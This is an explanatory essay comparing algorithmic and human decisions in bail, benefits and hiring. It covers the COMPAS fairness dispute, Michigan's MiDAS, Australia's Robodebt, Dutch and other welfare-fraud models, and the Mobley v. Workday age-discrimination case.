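### Could an algorithm jail fewer people?

A larger claim for software is that judges jail many of the wrong people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (working paper 2017, journal article 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on 758,027 New York defendants from the same five years. They trained a model on part of the data to predict who would miss court, using the current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on cases it had not seen. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

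To test whether judges knew about the risk and thought it worth taking, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. The additional people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. If judges ranked defendants well, these would have been the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others had a jailing rate 13 percentage points higher and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points. This part of the evidence is strong because it concerns people whom lenient judges released and whose behaviour is on record.

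The best-known result requires more guesswork. The researchers calculated that if the city jailed people strictly in order of predicted risk, it could jail 42% fewer of them with no increase in missed court dates, which the New York analysis counts as crime. Or it could jail the same number and reduce missed court dates by about 25%. Either policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed them for good reasons that were not recorded in the file, the policy would work less well than the simulation suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues tried fairly extreme assumptions of this kind and still found gains. In data on felony defendants from 40 large urban US counties, the reduction in jailing was smaller, at 24.5%.

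They also trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide. Releasing defendants in order, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to release, worked better than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern in a particular case, whether a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average. A judge may be sincere when she explains that something about a defendant worried her, but such impressions don't seem to have improved judges' predictions.

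According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a suitably designed policy could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. This is compatible with the 7.9-point gap that Arnold and colleagues found, because Kleinberg's team simulated changes in who goes to jail and trained its New York model on missed court dates, while Arnold's team held the release rate at 73%, counted new arrests as well, and compared people of equal risk. A policy that jails far fewer people can benefit Black defendants as a group and still treat them worse than white defendants who are no less risky.

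None of this shows what would happen if a court adopted the model, because that depends on how judges use its recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their figures aren't meant to suggest letting algorithms decide, and that judges may not follow the recommendations. Judges often override them, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Recommendations may also change how judges decide. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected the judge's reputation if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

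### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from Equivant, formerly called Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an audit of the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding on pretrial release.

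As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the journalists used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone rated in 2013 and 2014. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. They then counted who had been arrested for a new offence within two years of being scored, treating medium and high scores together as high risk:

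| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, high score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants far more often than that of white defendants. Its false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had got a high score, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). It underestimated risk far more often for white defendants. Its false negative rate, the share of rearrested people who had got a low score, was 48% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants.

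Selective labels were less of an obstacle here, because ProPublica followed people for two years rather than only until trial. Defendants spent an average of 623 days out of jail, so even those a judge initially detained usually had time to reoffend. But the audit was less relevant to bail, because the journalists tested the COMPAS score for reoffending but not the one for missing court, and they did not examine whether judges followed either score.

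Northpointe (now Equivant) replied that there was no bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the journalists' statistics ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. The company preferred to use the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high score who go on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own table, this was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). A high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups and was, if anything, wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

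### Why both sides could be right

The two sides had divided the same counts in different ways. ProPublica started with people who were not rearrested and asked how many had received a high score, while Northpointe started with people who had a high score and asked how many were rearrested. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score usually cannot satisfy both sides. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a high score is equally reliable for both, then the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

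Invented figures show why. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants and a score that identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high score | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a high score | 500 | 300 |
| High scores that were wrong | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

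Group A has more reoffenders to find, so the score has to rate more of its members as high risk, and the same proportion of those ratings are wrong. These mistakes also fall on a smaller number of people, because fewer members of group A stay out of trouble. In general:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends and PPV is the positive predictive value. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the formula reproduces the 45% and 23% that the journalists reported.

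A developer could equalise only the false positive rates, by lowering group A's to 17% to match group B's. If high scores were to stay equally reliable for both groups, the score would then identify only 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's. Or the developer could give group B the same error rates as group A, 40% for both false positives and false negatives. Then only 39% of group B's high scores would be right, compared with 60% of group A's, and a judge who knew this would have reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's group.

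Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. Three conditions can all hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate: a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. They point out that this applies just as much to human decision-makers. The conflict was therefore not a defect of COMPAS, and replacing COMPAS with judges would not remove it.

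The theorem also affects the finding about New York's judges. Arnold and colleagues measured discrimination by averaging the gaps in the same two kinds of error that ProPublica compared. By that measure, even an unprejudiced judge who made the best possible use of incomplete information could appear to discriminate if the groups differed in average risk. Judges should be held to the same standard as COMPAS, whether or not one accepts Northpointe's defence of it. Anyone who does accept that defence should hesitate to call the whole 62% discrimination.

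We can't settle mathematically which measure should count, but knowing how the score is used can help us choose. Chouldechova shows that when a high score leads to a harsher penalty, unequal error rates cause people who would not have reoffended to be punished more often in one group than in another. This is a strong reason to care about false positives in bail, where the penalty is jail. If a high score instead leads to extra support, a false positive may benefit the person.

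### What made the score easier to check

ProPublica published less than two months after the latest criminal records it used, and by September researchers had a mathematical explanation of the dispute. Arnold and colleagues' data on judges ended in 2013, and their study appeared in a journal in 2022. These dates exaggerate how much harder it was to study the judges, because academic publishing is slow and ProPublica also had to wait two years to see who would reoffend. But it was still harder, because the journalists needed only public records and simple arithmetic, while the economists needed hundreds of thousands of cases, a rotating calendar of judges and an estimate of what jailed people would have done if released.

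Journalists can check COMPAS's predictions more easily than a judge's, mainly because COMPAS records a prediction for every defendant, including those who go to jail, while a judge records only a decision. If judges had to record a number from 1 to 10 for each defendant before ruling, journalists could run the same calculations on judges' predictions as they have on COMPAS's.

The audit was much less useful for finding the cause. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, but it couldn't tell which of the 137 questions were responsible. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment but kept the exact calculation secret. Defendants couldn't see it either, a complaint that reached Wisconsin's highest court in *State v. Loomis*.

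ProPublica also released its data, so others could check the journalists' work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the two-year data, which raised the measured reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the predictive values, which Northpointe had relied on in its defence, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

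Researchers are still arguing over data on the same defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compared how soon people reoffended and found no racial disparity within risk groups over short periods. It suggests that housing, jobs and social support may matter more as time passes. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that high scores were less reliable for white defendants, a statistically significant difference in predictive value. That weakens Northpointe's claim of equal reliability, though the difference in ProPublica's table is only four points and is borderline significant by a conventional test.

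*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes a good objection to using arrests to measure crime, as both ProPublica and Northpointe did. Reliable figures exist for who is arrested, but not for who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily, some predictions counted as correct for Black defendants reflect police behavior rather than crime. Correcting a score for racial bias may then cause little or no loss of accuracy in predicting actual crime.

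Their other main finding, that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data, is less well supported. They call ProPublica's dataset the training data for COMPAS, but the journalists assembled it from records of people COMPAS had already scored. It can show how common kinds of model behave when trained on such records, but not what Northpointe's own model learned from data the company has not released. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite earlier research in which COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

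All these re-audits use people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, so they reveal little about the scores courts use now. California has tried to make such checks routine. A state statute, quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), requires pretrial agencies to publish every item in their risk tools, with its scoring and weight. Since 2021 the state's Judicial Council has also had to publish yearly figures on risk levels, broken down by race and by whether the defendant was released or detained. Outsiders in California can look for the item that produces a disparity, which ProPublica could not do in Broward County, and can compare risk levels with judges' decisions.

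## Benefits: were the errors of automated systems caught sooner than those of caseworkers?

Benefit officials' errors ought to be easier to catch than those of a recruiter or a bail judge, because the officials decide millions of similar claims under detailed written rules and a claimant who loses can usually appeal. In the main US disability programs, appeals change many decisions, but they are slow and help only claimants who persist.

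### Does the result depend on the examiner?

Social Security Disability Insurance pays a monthly benefit to people whose health prevents them from working. An examiner in a state office makes the first decision, and a computer program usually gives each new application to the next examiner in line. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used this rotation to separate differences between examiners from differences between applicants, much as Arnold and colleagues used New York's rota of bail judges.

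The 2012 version of the study covers 2.1 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end, examiners' allowance rates ran from 17% to 64%. Part of that spread reflects local conditions and the mix of cases, but Maestas and colleagues still found a sizeable gap between examiners in the same office after adjusting for the mix. If one examiner's rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, her applicants were 2.3 points more likely to end up with benefits, counting any appeals. Applying that to the whole range, from an examiner who refuses everyone to one who allows everyone, gives the study's best-known figure:

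0.23 × (1 − 0) = 23%

For 60% of applicants, the first decision could depend on which examiner reviewed the file, and for 23%, the final outcome could too.

But hardly any examiners are that extreme. Over the range from 17% to 64%, the calculation gives 0.23 × 0.47, or about 11%. If the average examiner in each office had decided every claim, only about 2% of final outcomes would have changed. Maestas and colleagues also note that a claim on which examiners would disagree was not necessarily decided wrongly. Disagreement mattered most where the evidence left the most to judgement. The final outcome could depend on the examiner for 32% of applicants with mental disorders, but only 16% of those with back, joint and similar complaints.

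Appeals account for most of the fall from 60% to 23%. Three-quarters of the refused applicants who appealed eventually won. But about 35% of refused applicants never reached a hearing, and those whose cases reached a judge waited an average of 811 days. Appeals also correct strict examiners but not lenient ones, because nobody appeals against being given a benefit.

### Who checks the judges?

The administrative law judges who hear these appeals also disagree with each other. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated how often different judges would allow a typical claim, holding constant the claimant's impairment, age and other recorded facts. The allowance rate was as much as 46 percentage points higher for a judge at the 95th percentile of leniency than for one at the 5th. The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, and officials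 credited training and quality checks. The Social Security Administration was running five kinds of quality review, which cost at least $11 million in 2016, but had never evaluated whether they worked. It cut back two of them that year to free staff for the backlog.

*Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) gives more recent figures. In the 2023 fiscal year, judges with a substantial caseload allowed 57% of claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. The inspector general's staff interviewed 27 hearing-office employees, who mentioned judges' readings of the evidence, local health care and the kinds of work people do in the area as reasons for the variation. Local health care and work can't explain much of the difference between judges in the same office, and in one office, one judge allowed 91% of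 claims and another allowed 21%.

The inspector general nevertheless concluded that an unusual allowance rate doesn't in itself indicate wrong decisions. The agency's Appeals Council had reviewed decisions by the 24 most extreme judges and agreed with most of these judges more than 70% of the time. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the Council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error. On a borderline claim, an award and a refusal might both pass. A claimant whom the 6% judge turns down may therefore have lost because of who heard her case, with no error for the Council to find.

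Outsiders have sometimes achieved more with the same statistic, a judge's approval rate. In 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a judge who approved nearly every claim. According to GAO, he went to prison in 2017 for his part in a scheme with a lawyer to fraudulently obtain benefits for thousands of claimants.

### Michigan: silence counted as fraud

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the program compared each claimant's benefit record with the quarterly wages that employers reported. If an employer hadn't broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter.

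Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reported $5,000 for the quarter. MiDAS would spread that evenly across all 13 weeks, at about $385 each, so she would appear to have hidden earnings throughout her unemployment.

The program then sent her a questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 days (14 by post), it marked her as having deliberately deceived the agency. It did the same if she denied deceiving the agency but gave "I needed the money" as her reason for thinking she was entitled to benefits. Penalties could be four times the supposed overpayment. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

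Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of old claims and posted messages to online accounts that people had stopped using, or sent letters to addresses from which its mail had already been returned. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022), missed the agency's messages for this reason and later lost his tax refunds. Another plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund six months later, and only afterwards accepted that he had been eligible all along.

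| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins deciding fraud cases |
| April 2015 | Claimants sue state officials in federal court |
| August 2015 | The agency switches off automatic fraud decisions |
| November 2015 | The US Department of Labor reports that the agency's practices broke federal law |
| February 2017 | The agency settles the 2015 suit and agrees to review the fraud findings |
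| August 2017 | The agency finishes its review and is refunding $20.8 million |
| July 2022 | Michigan's Supreme Court rules that claimants can seek damages from the state |
| January 2024 | A court approves a further $20 million settlement |

The error rate depends on which cases one counts. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an early stage of the review, when the state had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the complete figures. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and nobody had appealed, and 44% of another 22,589 cases that had started with the computer and then gone to an investigator.

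This is unusually close to a direct comparison of software with caseworkers, and the software did far worse. But the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty, and staff could use the same decision rules as the program. The caseworkers' error rate of 44% is also terrible. Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had still received benefits they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't intended to cheat. Michigan law requires intent for fraud, and the program had no means of judging it.

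It is also unclear how much of the harm came from automation. According to the District Court's opinion, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication", but the agency's own review attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer. The parties used the term inconsistently. A finding could pass through several stages, and a clerk's click on a button at one of them might count as human involvement.

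### Robodebt: unlawful before it began

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual figures. The government averaged a benefit recipient's annual income from tax office records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the recipient had reported. A student who earned A$26,000 in a six-month job and honestly claimed benefits for the other six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would then have to disprove the resulting debt, perhaps with payslips several years old. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and the earnings of people on benefits often vary.

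Government lawyers found the fault before the scheme sent out its first demand. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services asked for legal advice and was told in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". A pilot still began in April 2015, and the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. The government stopped only after conceding a court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

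Claimants had been winning individual cases for years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. A win cleared only that claimant's debt, and the government could go on applying the same calculation to everyone else. First-instance rulings generally went unpublished, so the next claimant's lawyer might not know about them. The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include publishing significant first-instance rulings and making sure that senior officials see them.

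*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Federal Court put the total debts at A$1.763 billion. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and settled a class action. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

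The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the foreword to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*. The question of who was personally responsible took longer still. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation.

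### Arkansas: a formula for hours of care

In January 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to set how many hours of home care disabled people on one of its Medicaid programs could have. Nurses, who had previously used their discretion, now filled in an assessment, and the formula sorted each person into a category with a fixed allowance. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could tell her only that the computer had decided, as the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018.

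Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. During the litigation it emerged that the software vendor had left diabetes out of the calculation and miscoded cerebral palsy, errors that gave many people too few hours. In November 2017, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients. A trial judge struck down the formula in May 2018, some 28 months after it took effect, because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public. He therefore did not need to decide whether it measured anyone's needs correctly.

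### Why readable rules went unchallenged

All three systems ran on rules that people had written, but being able to read a rule does little good if the people who can read it are content with it. Anyone with access to MiDAS's decision rules could have seen that a missing reply led to a finding of fraud, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. Yet MiDAS decided fraud cases for 22 months, and Robodebt lasted four and a half years.

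Some of the people responsible for Michigan's system wanted the result it produced. A contractor had recommended automation partly because, in words the District Court quotes, "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Caseworkers' discretion had been protecting claimants, and the program removed it. An inspector who checked the software against its specification would have found it working as intended. In Arkansas, however, the software departed from the policy it was supposed to apply, so comparing the two could have exposed the coding errors before anyone lost care.

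Claimants saw only their own letters. The royal commission recommended opening the rules of automated systems to independent experts. Robodebt's history suggests that someone must also be required to act on what those experts find, because the government continued the scheme despite legal advice and a series of tribunal defeats.

Once somebody with authority acted, though, written rules made correction much easier. Michigan's reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to reply. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reported that by February 2019 nearly 40,000 people had received refunds and only about 500 had yet to claim theirs. Australia could cancel debts by searching for those that used averaging, without deciding whether each person had told the truth.

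Nothing similar is possible for disability claimants who were assigned a strict examiner. Maestas and colleagues estimate that 15.4% of applicants ended up without benefits because of which examiner they were assigned, but cannot identify those applicants. The inspector general published reports on judges with outlying allowance rates in 2012 and 2017. Far fewer judges now allow more than 70% of claims, but the range of allowance rates was about as wide in 2023 as in 2010. By that comparison, the automated errors were caught sooner, but they had also spread faster, since no single examiner could have accused tens of thousands of people in two years.

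Compensation was harder to automate than refunds. The federal judge in Cahoo's case refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because people had encountered different faults at different stages and suffered different losses. A later ruling in the same case, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and had several levels of appeal before they lost any money. The separate $20 million settlement in state court covered only people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Bridge Michigan put their number at just over 3,000 and reported that the legal battle lasted nearly nine years.

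### The Dutch childcare scandal

Neither software nor officials were solely to blame when the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. From 2013, the authority used a machine-learning model to flag risky applications, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined each flagged application without being told why its risk score was high.

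Officials, not the model, ordered parents to repay benefits. They often demanded a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and courts upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Officials also investigated all the parents who used a particular childcare agency because they suspected the agency. A parent with a foreign passport could have come under scrutiny because of the model, an official's suspicion or her choice of agency.

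The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017. A parliamentary committee described an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, partly so that people would not have to wait for an individual assessment. Many still waited years for a decision on their full losses. Officials had to reconstruct what had happened to each family because, unlike in Australia, there was no single faulty calculation to search for.

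### Audits of learned fraud models

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and published its analysis with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023. The model combined 315 inputs, including caseworkers' impressions of people, in hundreds of decision trees, so nobody could work out its policy by reading it, as they could with MiDAS's rules. The journalists changed the details of invented recipients and compared their scores, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score.

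The journalists learned much more about how the model selected people than anyone has learned about an individual disability examiner's reasons. But the city had stopped using the model in 2021, after its audit office warned of possible bias, so the journalists' diagnosis came too late for the people the model had selected. Access to the model also does not solve the selective labels problem, which arose because the training data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate.

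Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in 2025. The city used only 15 characteristics, left out nationality and sex, chose a model whose workings people could follow, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. In early tests, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap.

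In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on real applications for three months and compared it with its caseworkers. The model was again biased, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigating, so the city abandoned it. Amsterdam found the faults within months because it had decided beforehand what to measure and was willing to stop, neither of which depended much on the model being readable. Cities seldom test new instructions for caseworkers this way, though they could.

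Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has tested a model it was already using to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that this internal fairness analysis had found statistically significant differences in whom the model selected, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request. The department had not tested for differences by race or sex, and it blacked out the details showing which age groups or nationalities the model selected too often.

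The department saw no immediate cause for concern, because a member of staff makes the final decision on every flagged claim. That safeguard does not help an honest claimant who waits for an advance while someone checks her file. It also depends on the staff member's judgement, and in Michigan, reviewers reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled.

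## Does a discrimination case go better against software or against people?

The people Michigan's program accused of fraud could trace the accusation to a rule that treated silence as guilt. Someone who suspects that an employer rejected her because of her race, sex or age can seldom point to a rule. She has to prove discrimination without seeing how the employer decided, and US courts have made that difficult when the decision was left to someone's discretion.

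### Suing over human discretion

A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment rarely has an admission of bias. She usually shows that she was qualified and that the job went to someone outside her group. The employer then gives a reason, and her lawyers try to show that it is false. If the man who got the job was less qualified, or the manager has changed his story, a jury may infer that the real reason was her sex. This method handles one decision at a time, and it works poorly against a recruiter who sincerely believes a false explanation of his own decision and wrote nothing down.

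A plaintiff claiming disparate impact doesn't have to prove motive, but does have to identify the practice that caused the harm. Clara Watson, a Black teller at a Texas bank, applied for four promotions, and white candidates got all of them. The bank had no precise criteria and relied on supervisors' opinions of the candidates. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees could use disparate impact to challenge this kind of judgement as well as written tests. Otherwise an employer could have escaped the doctrine by letting managers go by their impressions. But four justices added that a plaintiff must isolate the specific practice behind the disparity. That is easy with a test that has a pass mark and hard with a general impression. Congress softened this requirement in 1991 by letting plaintiffs treat a whole process as one practice if its elements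 can't be separated for analysis.

Against prosecutors and courts, plaintiffs usually have to rely on the Constitution, which prohibits only intentional discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Georgia death penalty case, the statistics were unusually thorough. David Baldus and his colleagues had studied more than 2,000 murder cases and found that, after accounting for 39 other factors, a defendant whose victim was white was 4.3 times as likely to get a death sentence. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound and still ruled against McCleskey, 5–4. It reasoned that because criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court should demand "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion. Every jury is a different group of people, and lawyers generally can't make jurors explain a verdict, so nobody could answer for the pattern as a whole.

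*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) was about how defendants can get the evidence they need to prove discrimination. Black men facing federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles suspected that prosecutors were singling out Black suspects. Their lawyers listed the 24 crack cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991, and the defendant in every one was Black. They asked for the government's records on how it chose cases. The Supreme Court held that they first needed some evidence that prosecutors had not prosecuted similar suspects of other races. The Court suggested that they could have looked for such suspects in California's state courts, but the best evidence was in the files they were asking for.

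For hiring and promotion, the greater obstacle is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Wal-Mart let local managers in about 3,400 stores decide on pay and promotion. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs but only 33% of the management jobs, and a group of them sued on behalf of roughly 1.5 million. To sue as a class, they needed a common question whose answer would help decide every woman's claim. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they had none. It reasoned that one manager might have favoured men while another treated everyone alike, and it called Wal-Mart's approach "a policy against having uniform employment practices". The plaintiffs had sworn statements from about 120 women, or one for every 12,500 members of the class.

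Any of the women could still sue alone, but a single lost promotion seldom justifies the cost of lawyers and statisticians. An employer that lets thousands of managers make the decisions is therefore harder to sue than one that decides centrally, even if both produce the same gap between men and women.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers that send every application through the same software have, in a sense, centralised their screening. Workday, a California company, sells personnel software that can score and rank applicants. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability who says that employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* traces the case through its first three years.

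In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint but let him try again. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". *Watson*'s requirement that plaintiffs identify a practice thus applies to software too.

Mobley's second complaint described his applications in more detail, and in July 2024 Lin accepted that using algorithmic tools to screen applicants was a specific practice. According to the Clearinghouse, she cited both the number of rejections and their timing. Some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, which suggested that no person had read it. She let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims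 of intentional discrimination.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. If employers reject 98% of applicants for such jobs, and each decision is independent, an average candidate who applies for 100 of them has a 13% chance of being rejected every time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The number of rejections was enough at a stage where the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, but at trial he would also have to compare applicants over 40 with younger ones.

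In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join a nationwide claim of age discrimination. She wrote that he had adequately alleged "a unified policy", namely the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday objected that its tools' effects on applicants could differ between employers, for instance because a tool might learn from each employer's own workforce. Lin replied that the critical question was whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she thought common evidence could answer this question, however much weight particular employers gave to the system's recommendations.

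Workday's customers are separate companies, yet the applicants they rejected have a common question for the moment, which the class in *Dukes* lacked even though the managers all worked for Wal-Mart. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

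But the two rulings applied different tests. *Dukes* was a class action, which requires a judge to examine the evidence for a common question before the case goes ahead. Age claims use a separate procedure in which people must opt in, and at the first stage a judge asks only whether the complaint makes substantial allegations that those people are in a similar position. Bloomberg Government calls this a "low bar". After the two sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask the court to break up the group, and the court will then fully consider Workday's argument about differences between employers. If each employer had its own model, the case will look more like *Dukes*. Mobley's race claims come under Title VII, which does not use the opt-in procedure, so a class of Black applicants would have to meet the *Dukes* test.

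### Where the Workday case stands

In July 2025 Lin extended the group to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday had to identify the customers who used its AI features. According to KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, the notice went to people who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, at age 40 or older, and gave them until March 7, 2026 to join. By April thousands had joined, a large number for a discrimination suit but a tiny fraction of the people who may have been eligible.

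Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026. She found the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have ruled the other way, so the same claim would fail in Chicago or Atlanta. In July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal on the point. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports her reasoning that an early appeal would not materially speed up the case, in which the parties were still exchanging evidence.

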